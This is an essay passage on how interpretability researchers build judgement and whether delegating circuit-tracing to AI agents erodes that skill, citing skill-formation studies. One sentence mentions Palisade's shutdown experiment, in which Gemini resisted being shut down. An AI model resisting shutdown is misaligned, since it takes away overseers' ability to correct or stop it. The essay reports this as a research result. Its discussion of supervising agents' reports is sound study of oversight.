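Passing as an insider is also an imperfect test of judgement. The judges assessed whether Collins's answers sounded right, and their verdict doesn't show that he could have found a fault in a detector or noticed a new source of error in its data. He had been talking to physicists for decades, long enough to trace many circuits, so conversation is not necessarily a quicker route to good judgement.

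### How interpretability researchers describe their own judgement

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, believes that close contact with details is important for choosing good research ideas. He uses the term *research intimacy* for knowledge of raw observations that are not yet part of a field's accepted theory. He gives the example of memorising what hundreds of neurons in InceptionV1 respond to and how earlier neurons produce those responses. He can then test general claims about networks against these concrete cases.

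Knowing individual neurons in detail could plausibly improve high-level reasoning. Someone with that knowledge who hears that every neuron has one meaning, or that none does, can think of counterexamples at once, while someone who knows only the general theory has to look for them. Olah doesn't have to recall every neuron for this to be useful, and his readers can follow the resulting argument without having memorised any.

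Olah also defends qualitative research, in which people learn from close observation before they have a good way to measure what they see. In an essay, he and Adam Jermyn argue that some observations have so much structure that they are unlikely to be an accident of the method. For example, a poor choice of images would probably not make a family of neurons appear to detect the same curve at evenly spaced angles.

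An observer can correctly conclude that a pattern isn't due to chance but still be wrong about its source. For example, Heap and colleagues found interpretable features in random networks, but these features probably reflected structure in the text the networks processed.

Jack Lindsey, who worked with the researchers who discovered the Assistant Axis, also likes to explore a model before he chooses a task. People who explore this way see many examples of how a model's activations vary, which may help them learn the regular cues that Kahneman and Klein think intuition depends on.

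Nanda's two-week limit on exploration keeps a researcher from spending months on an idea without feedback. The task that follows provides that feedback, as long as its result could have counted against the idea. Changing the prompt in Palisade's shutdown experiment was such a test, because Gemini could have kept resisting after the change.

Nanda also points out, in advice for new researchers, that people learn some research skills much faster than others. They find out within minutes whether their code runs, but may need months to find out whether they chose a good project. A researcher could therefore become skilled at running experiments on circuits long before she can judge well which experiments are worth running. She can develop that judgement faster by writing down in advance what she expects an experiment to show or a more experienced colleague to think.

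These accounts have more in common than the argument over curiosity suggests. Olah and Lindsey emphasise exposure to detail and Nanda emphasises checking, but a researcher plausibly needs some of both. The accounts are weak evidence about whether detailed understanding is necessary, though. All three men are successful and learned the field by working closely with networks, so they can't report what would have happened if they had learned it another way. Kahneman and Klein also warn that skilled people are often unaware of the cues that guide them, so even if Olah is right that he has good judgement, he may be wrong about how he got it.

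### When AI agents do the detailed work

AI agents can now label neurons, run ablations and audit models, so a new researcher could study mechanisms for years without tracing one herself. An experiment on programmers suggests she might learn less that way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without help.

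The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. They finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. This is worrying if people are expected to supervise AI-written work, because a supervisor has to notice when something is wrong and work out why.

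Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write everything, or relied on it to fix each error, generally did badly. Those who asked it about concepts, or to explain the code it had written, generally did much better. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these styles at random, so the people who asked such questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

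The experiment also measured only what people learned about one library in about an hour, and they took the quiz straight afterwards. An experienced researcher who delegates work she already knows how to do might lose much less, and might even learn more in total if an agent lets her examine fifty circuits in the time it would have taken to trace one.

Other trials have found similar effects over longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one with about a thousand high-school students. Those who practised maths with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Someone who looked only at the practice results would have judged the tutor a success. A laboratory that measures its researchers by how many circuits they explain with agents could make the same mistake.

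The review also describes a trial in which 968 participants did the work themselves, practising responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The review cautions that such trials assigned people to different tools but did not control how they thought while using them. So it is plausible, but not established, that people learn less from some tools because they do less of the thinking.

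Delegation may also worsen the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. Suppose an agent reports that a model has a circuit for detecting when a user is lying, and the report includes a neat diagram with each part labeled. A researcher who reads it could feel that she understands the circuit, even though she couldn't predict what would happen if someone ablated one of its heads.

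She may also stop checking. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people who oversee automatic systems become more passive and less vigilant. They think people should keep supervising algorithms that replace human judgement, but admit that good supervision is hard to maintain.

Many of the people who now oversee interpretability agents learned to trace circuits by hand, and they can use that experience to judge an agent's report. Their successors may not have it. If judging these reports well requires that experience, the field could gradually lose the ability even as it produces more explanations every year. If interactional expertise is enough, the successors could learn to judge the reports by discussing them with experienced colleagues, at least while those colleagues are still around.

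Laboratories can take precautions before they resolve this question. They could ask new researchers to trace a few circuits themselves, with an agent that criticises their reasoning but doesn't supply the answer. They could also plant errors in some of the agents' reports and record who finds them. That would give supervisors the quick, clear feedback they otherwise lack and show whether people who had traced circuits were any better at checking reports.
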